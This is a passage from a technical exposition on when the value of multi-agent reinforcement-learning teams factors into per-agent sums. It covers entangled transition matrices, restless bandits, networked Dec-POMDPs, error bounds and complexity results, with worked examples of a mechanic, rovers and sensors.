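Consider A's reward alone and apply a single product matrix to it. The two factors act separately, and $P_Be=e$ because the probabilities in each row of $P_B$ sum to one. Hence

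$$(P_A\otimes P_B)(r_A\otimes e)=(P_Ar_A)\otimes(P_Be)=(P_Ar_A)\otimes e.$$

B's matrix has vanished. Taking the weighted sum over $j$ gives $P(r_A\otimes e)=(\bar P_Ar_A)\otimes e$, with $\bar P_A=\sum_jx_jP_A^{(j)}$. The result has the same form as the vector we started from, a function of A's situation times a vector of ones, so we can apply $P$ again as often as we like. After $t$ steps we have $(\bar P_A^{\,t}r_A)\otimes e$, and summing with the discounts gives

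$$Q_A=(I-\gamma\bar P_A)^{-1}r_A.$$

The same steps give $Q_B$. Negative weights cause no problem, because the entries of $\bar P_A$ are A's marginal transition probabilities, which are never negative. A's expected total reward depends only on how A moves, even if the agents' paths are strongly correlated.

### One mechanic and two machines

Chen and Peng illustrate the difference between coupling and entanglement with two agents of which only one can be active at a time. A coin decides which. The agents are coupled, because one is idle exactly when the other is active. But once the coin has landed they move separately, so with a fair coin the joint matrix is

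$$P=\tfrac12\,P_A^{\text{active}}\otimes P_B^{\text{idle}}+\tfrac12\,P_A^{\text{idle}}\otimes P_B^{\text{active}},$$

which is separable.

Suppose one mechanic looks after two machines and services one per step. A serviced machine always works at the next step. A neglected machine stays broken if it is broken, and breaks down with probability ½ if it is working. Each machine earns 1 for every step in which it works, and $\gamma=0.9$. The rewards depend only on the states, so we can use state values instead of Q-values, with the smaller transition matrix over states.

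Suppose the mechanic tosses a coin. If both machines are broken, exactly one will work at the next step, whereas two independent machines with the same individual chances would both work a quarter of the time. The value still splits, with a working machine contributing 7.10 and a broken one 5.81, whatever the condition of the other.

Now let the mechanic go to whichever machine is in the worse state, and toss a coin only if they are in the same state. A broken machine is sure of service if the other one works, but has only an even chance if the other is broken too. Its law of motion therefore varies with the other's state, and the sum is lost:

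| Mechanic's rule | Both broken | One broken | Both working | Four-term test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 11.61 | 12.90 | 14.19 | 0 |
| Go to the worse machine | 13.05 | 14.50 | 15.50 | −0.45 |

The second rule earns more from every starting state, and it is in fact optimal for this team.

### Rewards that expose entanglement

By the converse theorem, if the value splits for every choice of $r_A$ and $r_B$, then $P$ is separable. For one particular choice, the value of an entangled process may still split. This happens trivially if both rewards are zero, or if each machine earns a flat fee of 1 per step whether or not it works, even under the mechanic's second rule. A discount factor of zero is the other trivial exception, because only the immediate reward then counts, and that is a sum by assumption.

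The proof starts from an entangled $P$ and constructs a reward for which the split fails. It uses the matrix $U=(1-\gamma)(I-\gamma P)^{-1}$, which holds the probabilities of where the team will be after a random number of steps, if the process continues after each step with probability $\gamma$. Chen and Peng show that $U$ is separable exactly when $P$ is. If $P$ is separable, so is $U$, because $U$ is a weighted sum of powers of $P$ and a product of separable matrices is separable. If $U$ is separable, so is $P$, because $P$ can be recovered from $U$ through a power series in $I-U$, which converges because every eigenvalue of $I-U$ has absolute value below one. An entangled $P$ therefore gives an entangled $U$, which has a part outside the space spanned by the separable matrices. Chen and Peng describe every direction outside that space, and a singular value decomposition reduces one of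 them to a reward $v$ for one agent, say B, and two situations of A between which B's expected total differs. With $r_A=0$ and $r_B=v$, the value of B's reward depends on A.

This proof uses the strict split, in which the expected total of each agent's own reward depends only on that agent's own state and action. Additivity is a weaker property. Suppose that A moves independently of B, and B always moves to the place A has just left. B's current reward depends on B's position, but all its later rewards depend on where A is now and where A will go. The value is therefore a function of A's position plus a function of B's, and it passes the four-term test for every choice of rewards, even though B's motion depends entirely on A and the joint matrix is entangled. Additivity is enough for a planner who only needs to store the value compactly, but not for one who wants to compute B's share from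 B's own data.

### Each agent's own law of motion

The directions outside the separable space also tell us what separability demands in practice. Write $x=(s_A,a_A)$ and $y=(s_B,a_B)$ for the two agents' current situations, and $x'$ and $y'$ for the next ones. The transition matrix is orthogonal to all those directions exactly when

$$\sum_{x'}P(x',y'\mid x,y)\ \text{ does not depend on } x,\qquad \sum_{y'}P(x',y'\mid x,y)\ \text{ does not depend on } y.$$

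The left-hand condition means that the probabilities of B's next situation don't depend on A's present situation, and the right-hand condition means the same with A and B swapped. Neither condition restricts how the two agents' next moves correlate. Such a process is called a Markovian coupling. The lecture notes *MC basics* define it as a pair of chains that run together so that each, observed alone, follows its own transition matrix.

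These conditions are equalities, and there are 1,620 of them for two agents with ten state–action pairs each. A transition matrix drawn at random would almost certainly be entangled, so the value splits exactly only when the structure of the problem makes the equalities hold.

The same condition appears in physics, where two experimenters in distant laboratories each choose a measurement and record its outcome. The no-signalling condition requires that neither experimenter's choice affects the statistics of the other's outcomes. Al-Safi and Short (2013), in *Simulating all non-signalling correlations via classical or quantum theory with negative probabilities*, proved that the joint outcome probabilities satisfy this condition exactly when they are a weighted sum of products, with weights that add up to one but may be negative. This is the same as the characterisation of separable matrices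 if we treat the choice of measurement as an agent's current situation and the outcome as its next one.

Negative weights are unavoidable here. In an example from an appendix by Chen and Peng, two agents are each in state 0 or 1. Each agent's next state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, whatever the current states are. The two next states always match, unless both agents are currently in state 1, in which case they always differ. No mixture with positive weights can produce this, because it would have to consist of pairs of rules fixed in advance, one for each agent. Any pair that gives matching next states in the other three cases also gives them when both agents are in state 1. A combination of four products, one with weight −½, reproduces the pattern exactly. The same pattern defines a Popescu–Rohrlich box, a hypothetical device whose correlations are stronger than quantum mechanics allows.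 Abramsky and Brandenburger (2011), in *The Sheaf-Theoretic Structure Of Non-Locality and Contextuality*, list it among the cases that signed weights can represent. The value splits because each agent's next state is a fair coin toss as far as its own rewards are concerned.

With three or more agents, the value can split even when the joint law of motion is not a combination of products. Suppose agents 1 and 2 each toss a fair coin for their next state, and agent 3's state decides whether the coins match. Combinations of three-way products cannot represent this, because the joint behaviour of agents 1 and 2 varies with agent 3's state. But each agent's own law of motion does not depend on the other agents' states, so with individual rewards the value is still a sum over agents.

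### What this means for full-state policies

In a team with transition independence, B's state can affect A's motion only by changing A's choice of action. A local policy prevents this, and if the agents also randomise independently, $P$ is a single product. Under a full-state policy, A's action probabilities can vary with B's state, and if that affects where A goes next, the right-hand condition above normally fails. Scharpff and colleagues were right in the sense that full observation normally breaks the split when the agents use what they see of each other. In the example with the negative weight, however, the value still splits because each agent's own transition probabilities stayed the same, even though the agents could coordinate their moves only by looking at both states.

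A shared limit on actions makes the condition stricter. For the mechanic's rule to be separable, machine A's chance of service may depend only on A's condition, and B's chance only on B's. But the two chances always add up to one, so neither can vary. The only separable rules therefore service A with a fixed probability, whatever condition the machines are in. If both machines start broken, the best of these rules services each machine with probability one half, and it earns 11% less than going to the worse machine.

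A policy's Q-value can split between agents even when its state value does not. Chen and Peng recommend that practitioners learn local Q-values, noting that $V^{\pi}$ involves the expected immediate reward under the policy, which may not be a sum over agents even when the reward itself is. They add that a split in the Q-value directly implies a split in the value, but this also requires each agent's action probabilities to depend only on its own state. Suppose that fair coins give two agents fresh states at every step, that A takes action 1 if the states differ and action 0 if they match, and that A earns 1 for action 1. Current states and actions do not affect the future, so with $\gamma=0.9$ the Q-value is $a_A+4.5$, which depends on A alone. The value of a state is 5.5 if the two agents' states differ and 4.5 if they match, so the four-term test gives −2. The helper example of the previous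 section fails in the same way, and its transitions cannot be the cause because it lasts a single step.

### How large the error can be

An entangled process may be close to a separable one. Chen and Peng measure the entanglement $E$ by the distance from $P$ to the nearest separable matrix. With the total variation distance, $E=0.01$ means that for every current situation the two matrices place at most 1% of the probability differently. If $r_A$ and $r_B$ now stand for the largest rewards that A and B can earn in one step, the error of the split is at most

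$$\frac{4\gamma E\,(r_A+r_B)}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The bound has one factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ because misplaced probability can change the entire future return, and another because a new error can arise at every step. For $\gamma=0.9$, an entanglement of $E=0.01$ and rewards of at most 1, the bound is 7.2, which is more than a third of the team's largest possible return of 20. Once $E$ exceeds about 0.028, the bound is larger than the largest possible return and therefore uninformative. At $\gamma=0.99$, this happens once $E$ exceeds about 0.0025.

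The actual error can be far smaller than the bound. When the mechanic goes to the worse machine, a broken machine has a probability of either ½ or 1 of working at the next step, depending on the other machine. Any single estimate is off by at least ¼ in one of these cases, so $E$ is at least ¼ and the bound is at least 180. If each machine estimates its own transition probabilities from its own long-run record and computes its value from them, a broken machine has a value of 6.92 and a working one 7.69. The sum of these local values is within 0.12 of the true value whenever at least one machine works. It is off by 0.80 when both are broken, but under this rule they are never both broken after the first step.

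This is a good reason to weight the error by how often each state occurs, and Chen and Peng prove a second bound that does this. It averages over the policy's long-run distribution of states instead of taking the worst case, and it compares each agent's own next-step probabilities, not the whole team's. However, the guarantee no longer covers states the policy seldom visits. That hardly matters when measuring how well the present policy performs, but it could mislead someone who uses the local values to judge a different policy.

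### Restless bandits and index policies

The mechanic's problem is a small restless bandit, a model that Whittle introduced in 1988. There are $N$ agents, and a budget allows the planner to activate a fixed fraction of them at each step. Each agent's next state depends on its own state and on whether it is active, and idle agents keep changing too, which is why the bandit is "restless". An index policy gives every local state a priority and activates the agents with the highest priorities until the budget runs out. (The best-known priorities, the Whittle indices, come from a Lagrangian relaxation of the budget.)

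Index policies use the full state, since whether an agent becomes active depends on how many others are ahead of it in the queue. They are entangled for the same reason as the mechanic's second rule. But in a large population the queue is nearly predictable. Let $m$ be the vector of the fractions of agents in each state. As $N$ grows, $m$ settles near a fixed point $m^*$, and an agent can then tell from its own state almost exactly how likely it is to become active. Chen and Peng turn this into a bound on the entanglement of each agent $i$,

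$$E_i\le|S|^2\;\mathbb{E}\,\|m-m^*\|_\infty,$$

where $|S|$ is the number of local states and the norm picks out the state whose fraction deviates most. Extending earlier work by Gast and colleagues, they show that the expected deviation shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Adding up the errors of $N$ agents gives a total of order $\sqrt N$. The team's value generally grows in proportion to $N$, so the relative error falls like $1/\sqrt N$, and a hundred times as many agents should bring it down by a factor of about ten.

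The theorem rests on two assumptions about the limit of many agents. First, the fractions must converge to $m^*$ from every starting configuration (the uniform global attractor property). Second, $m^*$ must be non-degenerate, meaning that the budget runs out partway through a group of agents in the same state rather than exactly on the border between two groups. The result concerns the average error under the long-run distribution, so it allows large errors in unusual configurations.

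Chen and Peng use the result to explain why sums of local values have worked well in large applications, such as matching drivers with riders at DiDi and Lyft. This seems plausible, because those systems are large and drivers affect each other's prospects mainly through overall supply. But it is still an extrapolation, because a dispatcher matches particular drivers with particular requests, which is more complicated than choosing which drivers to activate.

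### Estimating entanglement from data

Practitioners usually judge a sum of local values by trying out the policy they derived from it. This can take a lot of work. The Lyft experiment needed a complicated design that switched between policies over time, and other teams had to collect large amounts of data to build simulators. Trying out the policy also doesn't show whether the sum was accurate or the policy was merely better than the previous one. Chen and Peng propose estimating the entanglement itself from a simulated run of the policy.

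For a restless bandit, and for weakly coupled teams in general, this requires only the policy. Record the states $s^1,\dots,s^T$ along the run, and look for the local rule $\pi'$ that best imitates agent A's actual behaviour:

$$E_A\;\lesssim\;\min_{\pi'}\;\frac{1}{2T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{a_A}\big|\pi(a_A\mid s^t)-\pi'(a_A\mid s_A^t)\big|.$$

The problem is convex and splits into a small problem for each local state. Under the mechanic's second rule, machine A is broken a quarter of the time in the long run, and the mechanic always comes. Another quarter of the time, A works while B is broken, and the mechanic never comes to A. The remaining half of the time, both machines work and the mechanic comes to A with probability ½. The local rule "always service A if it is broken, and with probability ½ if it is working" is off by ½ only when A works and B is broken, which gives an estimate of ¼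 × ½ = ⅛. No other local rule does better. For teams coupled in other ways, a similar formula compares A's one-step transition probabilities instead of its action probabilities.

A low entanglement estimate guarantees a small error, but a high one does not imply a large error, as the mechanic example shows. Chen and Peng present this as an advantage because it makes the measure a conservative test, so a practitioner can rely on the sum wherever entanglement is low. However, the test cannot show that the sum is inaccurate.

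The method was tested on a standard restless bandit benchmark in which each agent has four states, with up to 1,800 agents. The largest team has $4^{1800}$ joint states, more than $10^{1000}$. For each team size, a single simulation of an index policy for $5N$ steps (9,000 for the largest team) was used both to estimate the entanglement and to learn the local Q-values. The estimated entanglement of a single agent fell like $1/\sqrt N$, and the weighted error of the summed Q-values grew like $\sqrt N$, both as the theorem predicts. The method needed very little data compared with the number of joint states. But the test covers only one benchmark, under a type of policy for which the theory already guaranteed a good result. Testing a policy without that guarantee would be harder, and more useful to someone deciding whether to trust the summed Q-values.

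### Better policies and shared rewards

The theorem applies to evaluating a given policy, not to finding the best one. If a planner uses the local values to choose better actions, the new policy has a new transition matrix, which may not be separable even if the old one was. The entanglement therefore has to be estimated again after each improvement. Allowing only separable policies would restore the guarantee, but the mechanic would then have to keep deciding by coin toss. Where coordination helps, the search for a better policy tends to lead away from policies whose value splits exactly.

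The main theorem also does not cover rewards that depend on several agents at once, which are the ones that matter most in the work of Scharpff and colleagues. In an appendix, Chen and Peng extend their approach to fully cooperative games, in which all agents receive the same reward. Approximating this shared reward by a sum of individual rewards adds a second source of error. If the closest sum is off by at most $\delta$ in any situation, using it changes the value by at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, on top of any error from entanglement. For the two Mars rovers, whose joint photographs earn a bonus of 1, the closest sum is off by ¼. With $\gamma=0.9$, this could add an error of up to 2.5, even if the rovers' movements are completely independent.

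It is often better to keep the shared reward and let the two rovers share a component. The sufficiency proof still works if we treat all the agents in a component $e$ as one agent and all the remaining agents as the other. The expected total of $R_e$ then depends only on the states and actions of the agents in $e$, provided that the joint law of their transitions and action choices does not depend on anything outside $e$. The helper violates this condition because agent 1's need affects what happens in the component that the helper shares with agent 3. Under transition independence, local policies with independent randomisation satisfy the condition for every component.

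## Decentralised models whose value factors exactly

When every member of a transition-independent team acts on local information, the value of the joint policy is exactly a sum of terms, one for each reward component. Each term depends only on the policies of the agents in that component's scope. This holds even if agents see their own states imperfectly, as long as the team also has observation independence, meaning that what an agent observes depends only on its own state and action. Without this condition, one agent's actions can affect what another observes. Goldman and Zilberstein describe a rover that switches on a flashlight and so changes what another rover can see. The second rover's actions would then depend on the first rover's, although neither can affect where the other goes.

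### The theorem and its proof

Fix a local policy for each agent. At time $t$, agent $i$ has seen the observation history $\vec o_i^{\,t}$ and takes the action $a_i^t=\pi_i(\vec o_i^{\,t})$. Let $p_i^t$ be the probability of what happens to it next, which is the probability of its new state times the probability of its new observation:

$$p_i^t=T_i(s_i^t,a_i^t,s_i^{t+1})\;O_i(o_i^{t+1}\mid a_i^t,s_i^{t+1}).$$

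Given the starting state, the probability of a complete run is the product of the $p_i^t$ over all agents and all time steps. The total of component $e$ depends only on what happens to the agents in $e$, so we can sum over everything that might happen to the others. Take an agent $k$ outside $e$ and begin with its last step. Its final state and observation appear only in the factor $p_k^{h-1}$, and summing that factor over them gives 1. With this factor gone, the state and observation one step earlier appear only in $p_k^{h-2}$, which also sums to 1, and so on back to the start. All of agent $k$'s factors disappear. For the agents in $e$ we are left with

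$$\Pr(\text{run of }e)=b_e(s_e^0)\prod_{i\in e}\,\prod_{t=0}^{h-1}p_i^t,$$

where $b_e$ is the distribution of their starting states. No other agent's policy appears in this expression, and therefore

$$V(\pi)=\sum_e V_e(\pi_e).$$

The starting states can be correlated across the team, because the correlation only affects $b_e$, which no policy can change. Nair, Varakantham and colleagues (2005), in *Networked Distributed POMDPs*, prove the theorem by induction backwards from the last step, which relies on the same cancellation.

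The proof needs local policies to ensure that agent $k$'s state appears only in agent $k$'s own factors. Under a full-state policy, agent $i$'s action is $\pi_i(s^t)$, so $p_i^t$ also depends on $s_k^t$ for each agent $i$ in $e$. The sum over agent $k$'s final state is still 1 because no agent acts after the last step, but the sum over its state one step earlier is not, because the remaining factors depend on that state.

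Suppose that agent 1 in the helper example can take a precaution that cuts its chance of needing help from 0.6 to 0.2. A helper that sees both needs, and goes to agent 1 whenever agent 1 needs it, is free for agent 3 with probability 0.4 without the precaution and 0.8 with it. The precaution therefore doubles the expected total of $R_{23}$, from $0.4q$ to $0.8q$, even though agent 1 is outside that component's scope. A helper that chooses without seeing either need, and picks agent 3 with probability $y$, earns $qy$ from that component whatever agent 1 does.

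### The best joint policy is not a collection of local optima

The theorem tells a planner how to evaluate policies. Choosing them is a separate problem, because the components share agents. If the blind helper picks agent 1 with probability $x$, the team's value is

$$V(\pi)=px+q(1-x).$$

The helper can achieve at most $p$ for the first component and at most $q$ for the second, but it cannot achieve both, so the optimum is $\max(p,q)$. The sum $p+q$ is an upper bound, which the team reaches only if one of the two agents never needs help.

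In the chain of five agents, the coupling extends beyond a single component. Let agents 1, 3 and 5 need help with probabilities $p_1$, $p_3$ and $p_5$. Agent 2 picks agent 1 with probability $x$ and agent 3 otherwise, while agent 4 picks agent 5 with probability $y$ and agent 3 otherwise. Then

$$V(\pi)=p_1x+p_5y+p_3(1-xy),$$

and the best plan covers the two agents most likely to need help. If the probabilities are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, agent 4 should help agent 3. If $p_1$ falls to 0.4, agent 2 should turn to agent 3 and agent 4 should help agent 5 instead. Agent 4's best policy has changed because of agent 1, with which it shares no component. Agent 4 never has to observe agent 1 while the plan is running, but whoever draws up the plan has to take agent 1 into account.

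A planner that improves one agent's policy at a time can also get stuck below the optimum on this chain. Suppose the probabilities are 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, and that agent 2 currently helps agent 1 while agent 4 helps agent 3, for a value of 1.0. The value drops to 0.6 if only agent 2 switches, and to 0.9 if only agent 4 does. The team reaches the optimum of 1.1 only if both switch.

This leaves a constraint optimisation problem with one variable for each agent, whose possible values are that agent's local policies. Each reward component assigns a payoff to every combination of policies for the agents in its scope. Researchers have studied such problems for decades and have many algorithms for solving them. But an agent may have an astronomical number of policies, and the models below differ mainly in how they handle this.

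### Rovers that share sites

*Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes* (Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2004) treats teams with both kinds of independence in which each agent sees its own state exactly. In its main example, rovers that cannot communicate explore adjacent areas of a planet. Each rover earns a local reward for the data it collects, and the team receives a bonus or a penalty if two rovers collect at the same site on the border. For example, a site may be worth 8 if one rover visits it and 12 if two do, because the second set of data partly repeats the first. Each rover that visits receives 8, and the shared component subtracts 4 if both visit.

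The probability that a rover ever collects at a given site depends only on its own policy. Since the rovers move independently, the probability that both collect there is the product of the two probabilities. With $V_i$ for rover $i$'s expected local reward, $c_k$ for the bonus or penalty at shared site $k$, $G_k$ for the rovers that share it and $E_k^i$ for the event that rover $i$ collects there, the value is

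$$V(\pi)=\sum_i V_i(\pi_i)+\sum_k c_k\prod_{i\in G_k}P(E_k^i\mid\pi_i).$$

If two rovers each reach the site in the example with probability ½, they earn $4+4-4\times\tfrac14=7$ from it on average. The paper states that this function is "defined over policies and not states".

The formula is stronger than the general theorem because a rover's partner affects its value only through a handful of probabilities. The paper's coverage set algorithm exploits this. With two rovers and two shared sites, two numbers between 0 and 1 capture everything about rover 2's policy that matters for choosing rover 1's. For any fixed policy of rover 1, the value is a linear function of those two numbers, so its graph is a plane above a square. The algorithm finds rover 1's best policy at the four corners of the square and then at the points where the planes found so far intersect. When no intersection produces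 a new plane, the policies found include a best reply to every policy rover 2 could have. The algorithm then computes rover 2's best reply to each of these policies and keeps the best pair.

Becker and his co-authors generated 200 random problems with two rovers, five sites for each and ten units of time. Each rover had 50 local states and two actions, which allows $2^{50}$, or about $10^{15}$, local policies. In the problems they solved, the list contained on average only 59 policies with two shared sites, 217 with three and 230 with four. They skipped any problem whose list grew beyond 600, so these averages leave out the hardest cases. They solved 100% of the problems with two shared sites, 79% with three and 76% with four.

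The method's main weakness is that the number of intersections can grow exponentially with the number of shared sites. In a larger team, however, the number for each rover depends only on the sites that rover shares, and the short lists can serve as the domains of the constraint problem. *Scaling Up Decentralized MDPs Through Heuristic Search* (Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec, 2012) reports that Petrik and Zilberstein later recast the algorithm as a bilinear program, which was faster on all the available test problems and bounds the quality of its solution while it runs.

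### Sensors that track hidden targets

Nair and his co-authors drop the requirement that the agents' observations together reveal the state. Their model, the networked distributed POMDP (ND-POMDP), keeps both kinds of independence and writes the reward as a sum over small groups of agents. Their example is a network of sensors tracking two moving targets. Each sensor can scan in one of several directions or switch off. To track a target, two sensors must scan the same area at the same time, which earns a reward of 90 for one target and 70 for the other. A sensor has a 0.2 probability of missing a target that is present and a 0.1 probability of reporting one that is absent.

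The targets' positions belong to what the paper calls the unaffectable part of the state. They can influence every sensor's observations, but no sensor can influence them. Two sensors that watch the same spot therefore tend to report the same thing, so their observations are correlated. The theorem still holds because the factors of the agents outside a component sum to 1 for any given path of the targets, and no policy can alter that path, although it stays in the formula for every component.

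Hidden information makes policies much larger, because a sensor has to act on its whole observation history, while a rover that sees its own state exactly can ignore the past. With three actions and two possible observations, a sensor has seven histories over three steps, which gives $3^7=2{,}187$ policies. Over five steps, it has 31 histories and about $6\times10^{14}$ policies.

For networks without loops, Nair and colleagues give an exact method, the global optimal algorithm. In a chain of four sensors, it first finds sensor 4's best response to each policy of sensor 3 and records the value. It adds this value to the reward from sensors 2 and 3 acting together, finds sensor 3's best response to each policy of sensor 2, and continues in the same way to sensor 1. For a planning horizon of three steps, this takes about 14 million evaluations of pairs of policies, compared with $2\times10^{13}$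 possible joint policies. If the network has loops, the method can still work by trying every combination of policies for a set of sensors whose removal would break all the loops.

Their faster method, LID-JESP, improves the policies step by step. Neighbouring sensors exchange policies, each computes its best response, and the sensor with the largest gain in its neighbourhood switches to its new policy. Sensors that share no component can switch at the same time, because neither affects the other's gain. The team's value rises until no single sensor can improve it, so the team may stop at a local optimum like the one in the chain of helpers.

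Nair and his co-authors tested LID-JESP on networks of three, four and five sensors over at most six steps. It ran about ten times faster at longer horizons than versions that ignored the structure of the network. They ran the exact method only on chains of three and four sensors, where it was slower by orders of magnitude. Factoring reduces the number of combinations to compare, but not the number of policies available to each sensor. In *Not All Agents Are Equal*, Marecki, Gupta and colleagues (2008) still put the limit of earlier work at five agents.

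### Influence that runs one way

Transition independence is sufficient for an exact sum but not necessary. Scharpff and colleagues also list the transition-decoupled POMDP (Witwicki and Durfee, 2010) among the models whose value factors exactly, although in this model one agent can affect another's transitions. Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki (2015), in *Influence-Optimistic Local Values for Multiagent Planning*, explain that these effects must run in one direction and that only a small subset of agents may affect any given agent.

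Suppose rover 1 clears a track that rover 2 needs, while rover 2 has no effect on rover 1. The expected total of rover 2's own reward then depends on both policies, so its scope must include rover 1. Once a component's scope includes every agent that can affect the agents in it, directly or through others, the remaining agents' factors sum to 1, as in the proof. The factorisation is exact, but it is useful only if the enlarged scopes stay small. In a long chain in which each rover clears the way for the next, the last rover's reward depends on every policy in the team.

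A planner can sometimes avoid passing whole policies along such a chain. Suppose the track stays clear once rover 1 has cleared it, and rover 2 can learn nothing else about rover 1. Then rover 2's planning problem depends on rover 1's policy only through the probability that the track becomes clear at each time step. Many different policies of rover 1 may give the same probabilities, and they all leave rover 2 with the same problem. Becker and his co-authors similarly summarise a partner's policy by the probabilities that the partner completes certain tasks.

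Another approach is to assume directly that the value is a sum, whatever makes it one. Kumar, Zilberstein and Toussaint (2011) built a planning framework on this assumption, known as value factorisation. A method that needs only $V(\pi)=\sum_eV_e(\pi_e)$ applies equally to rovers with shared sites, sensor networks and teams with one-way influence. However, checking that the value factors requires an argument like the proof above, while independence can be checked from the transition and observation tables.

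Oliehoek, Spaan and Witwicki regard all these conditions as very strong. In a traffic network, for example, a change at one junction eventually affects all the others in both directions, so the enlarged scopes would include the entire city. The three researchers noted in 2015 that no method with guarantees on solution quality had scaled beyond 50 agents, even on problems with such special structure.

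### Solvers with error bounds

A planner for a team with local policies can work out how likely each joint state is at time $t$ under the plan so far, but it must plan without seeing which one occurs. Dibangoye, Amato and Doniec call this distribution the state occupancy, written $\eta$, and treat it as the state of a new planning problem with a single decision-maker. An action in the new problem is a set of rules for one time step that tells each agent what to do in each of its own states. The current occupancy and the chosen rules determine the next occupancy, so the new problem is deterministic.

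Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2013), in *Producing Efficient Error-bounded Solutions for Transition Independent Decentralized MDPs*, prove that over a finite horizon the optimal value in this new problem is the maximum of finitely many linear functions,

$$V_t^*(\eta)=\max_{v\in\Lambda_t}\sum_s\eta(s)\,v(s).$$

Each vector $v$ in the set $\Lambda_t$ lists the value of one fixed local policy over the remaining steps, starting from each joint state. The helper example has two vectors, $v(s)=s_1$ for always helping agent 1 and $v(s)=s_3$ for always helping agent 3. Averaging each over the possible needs and taking the larger result gives $\max(p,q)$ again.

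Every vector in this form is the value of a fixed local policy, so by the factoring theorem it is a sum along the reward's scopes. The optimal value is therefore a maximum of factored functions, though it isn't a factored function itself. For the chain of twenty agents with ten states each, we can store a vector as 1,900 numbers instead of $10^{20}$. How much this saves overall depends on the number of vectors, which the theorem does not limit.

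The 2013 algorithms allow a reward that depends on every agent, so they don't need small scopes. They keep an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value. They explore the occupancies where the upper bound is most promising until the bounds nearly meet. The upper bound starts from the value the team could achieve with full observation, and the lower bound comes from local policies. On a navigation problem with two agents, 9,801 joint states and a horizon of 100 steps, the bounds met at 76.39 after 198.5 seconds. The 2012 version had taken 1,033.7 seconds and still left a gap of 0.09. On randomly generated problems with 5 to 14 agents, the new algorithms found near-optimal policies in less than a day on average.

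### How hard the planning problems are

Complexity theorists classify a planning problem by how hard it is to decide whether some policy reaches a given value. The question is in P if an algorithm can answer it in polynomial time, and in NP if an algorithm can verify a proposed policy in polynomial time. NEXP allows exponential time for this verification. A problem is complete for a class if it is among the hardest in that class, and NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. In the table, "independent" means both transition-independent and observation-independent.

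| Model with a finite horizon | What an agent's action depends on | Complexity |
|---|---|---|
| MMDP | the joint state | P-complete |
| Independent Dec-MDP with a single goal state and equal action costs | its own state | P-complete |
| Independent Dec-MDP | its own state and the time | NP-complete |
| Independent Dec-POMDP | its observation history | at most NEXP |
| General Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP | its observation history | NEXP-complete |

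Goldman and Zilberstein assembled most of these results. They left open whether an independent Dec-POMDP, the class closest to the sensor network, is easier than the general case. Transition-decoupled POMDPs are also special Dec-POMDPs, so they are at most in NEXP. The complexity drops from NEXP to NP for the independent Dec-MDP because each agent can forget its history. Its policy then needs only one action for each local state and time step, which makes it short enough to write down and check.

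Small reward scopes alone would not have this effect, because the general problem is NEXP-complete even for two agents, where no scope can contain more than two agents. Restrictions on rewards can still save memory. In *Structural Results for Cooperative Decentralized Control Models*, Dibangoye, Buffet and Simonin prove that under mild conditions on the rewards, the optimal value function consists of linear functions of the hidden state, not of the agents' histories. They note that complexity results had until then made such savings look unlikely.

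The independent Dec-MDP, too, is hard even without many components to combine. Becker and his co-authors prove that it is NP-hard using a problem with two agents, one reward component and a single decision each. Each agent sees a random number from 1 to $N$ and chooses one of $M$ actions, and the team receives a penalty that depends on both numbers and both actions. If both agents saw both numbers, the planner could choose the pair of actions with the lowest penalty separately for each of the $N^2$ combinations. Restricting each agent to its own number makes the value easier to represent but harder to maximise, because each agent must then take the same action whatever the other has seen, and so the $N^2$ choices depend on one another.

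An MMDP can be solved in time polynomial in the number of joint states, but that number is exponential in the number of agents, so the MMDP's place at the top of the table can mislead. The factoring theorem gives independent Dec-MDPs an advantage here. For the chain of twenty agents, a planner can check a set of local policies by evaluating each neighbouring pair separately. The decision problem therefore remains in NP when the scopes have bounded size, even if the input consists only of the local models and the small reward tables.

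### Comparing like with like

Scharpff and colleagues contrast $V(\pi)$ in the decentralised models with $V^*(s)$ in the MMDP, so the two sides differ both in what the agents observe and in which function is supposed to factor. We can separate these differences by comparing the same function in both models. Under local policies, $V(\pi)$ is a sum along the reward's scopes, and so is the value of any one policy as a function of the state, such as $s_1$ for the policy that always helps agent 1. Under full-state policies, neither function is a sum in general, as agent 1's precaution and the optimal helper's value of $\max(s_1,s_3)$ illustrate.

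However, restricting agents to local information does not by itself make the optimal value a factored function of the starting state. Becker et al. define a Dec-MDP with a particular initial state, which the planner knows. We can therefore solve four versions of the helper problem with local policies, one for each combination of needs. The planner knows who needs help in each version and commits the helper accordingly. The four optimal values are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which is $\max(s_1,s_3)$ again, and the four-term test gives −1, as it did for the MMDP. Over several steps, the two models' optimal values usually differ, because local policies cannot react to what happens later to other agents.

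When Scharpff and colleagues build a policy's value from factored returns, they acknowledge the drawback that this gives the value of a given policy and no longer the optimal value function. They omit this distinction only when they compare models.

Each field has a practical reason for its choice of function. In an MMDP, the Bellman equation uses the optimal value of every possible next state, and the agents will see which one occurs. Agents with local policies will not see it, so their planner has to compare complete policies and can use a sum over policies to do so. Such a sum would be of little help in an MMDP even where one existed. In the twenty-agent chain, one agent's full-state policy has to specify an action for each of $10^{20}$ joint states at every time step, while a local policy specifies ten actions.

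## What a team loses by acting on local information

Agents that follow local policies cannot respond to information that only their teammates have received. The team's loss is the difference between the centralised optimum and the decentralised optimum. This loss can be tiny even when the team's optimal value does not factor, and large even when it does.

### Why the centralised optimum is never lower

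In a Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations, every joint local policy is also a full-state policy, one that ignores part of what the agents see. A maximum over a larger set cannot be smaller:

$$\max_{\pi\ \text{local}}V(\pi)\;\le\;\max_{\pi\ \text{full-state}}V(\pi).$$

A general Dec-POMDP needs a longer argument, because a local policy acts on an observation history, which is not a function of the present state. A controller that sees the state can still simulate the local policies. After each step it draws an observation for every agent, using the model's probabilities for the state and joint action that occurred, and then takes the actions that the local policies prescribe for the simulated histories. States, actions and rewards have the same distribution as in the Dec-POMDP, so the controller achieves the same value. Its policy is random and depends on the past, but neither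 feature can raise the value of an MDP above $V^*$. The Bellman equation for $V^*$ takes the maximum over actions in every state, and an average over actions cannot exceed that maximum.

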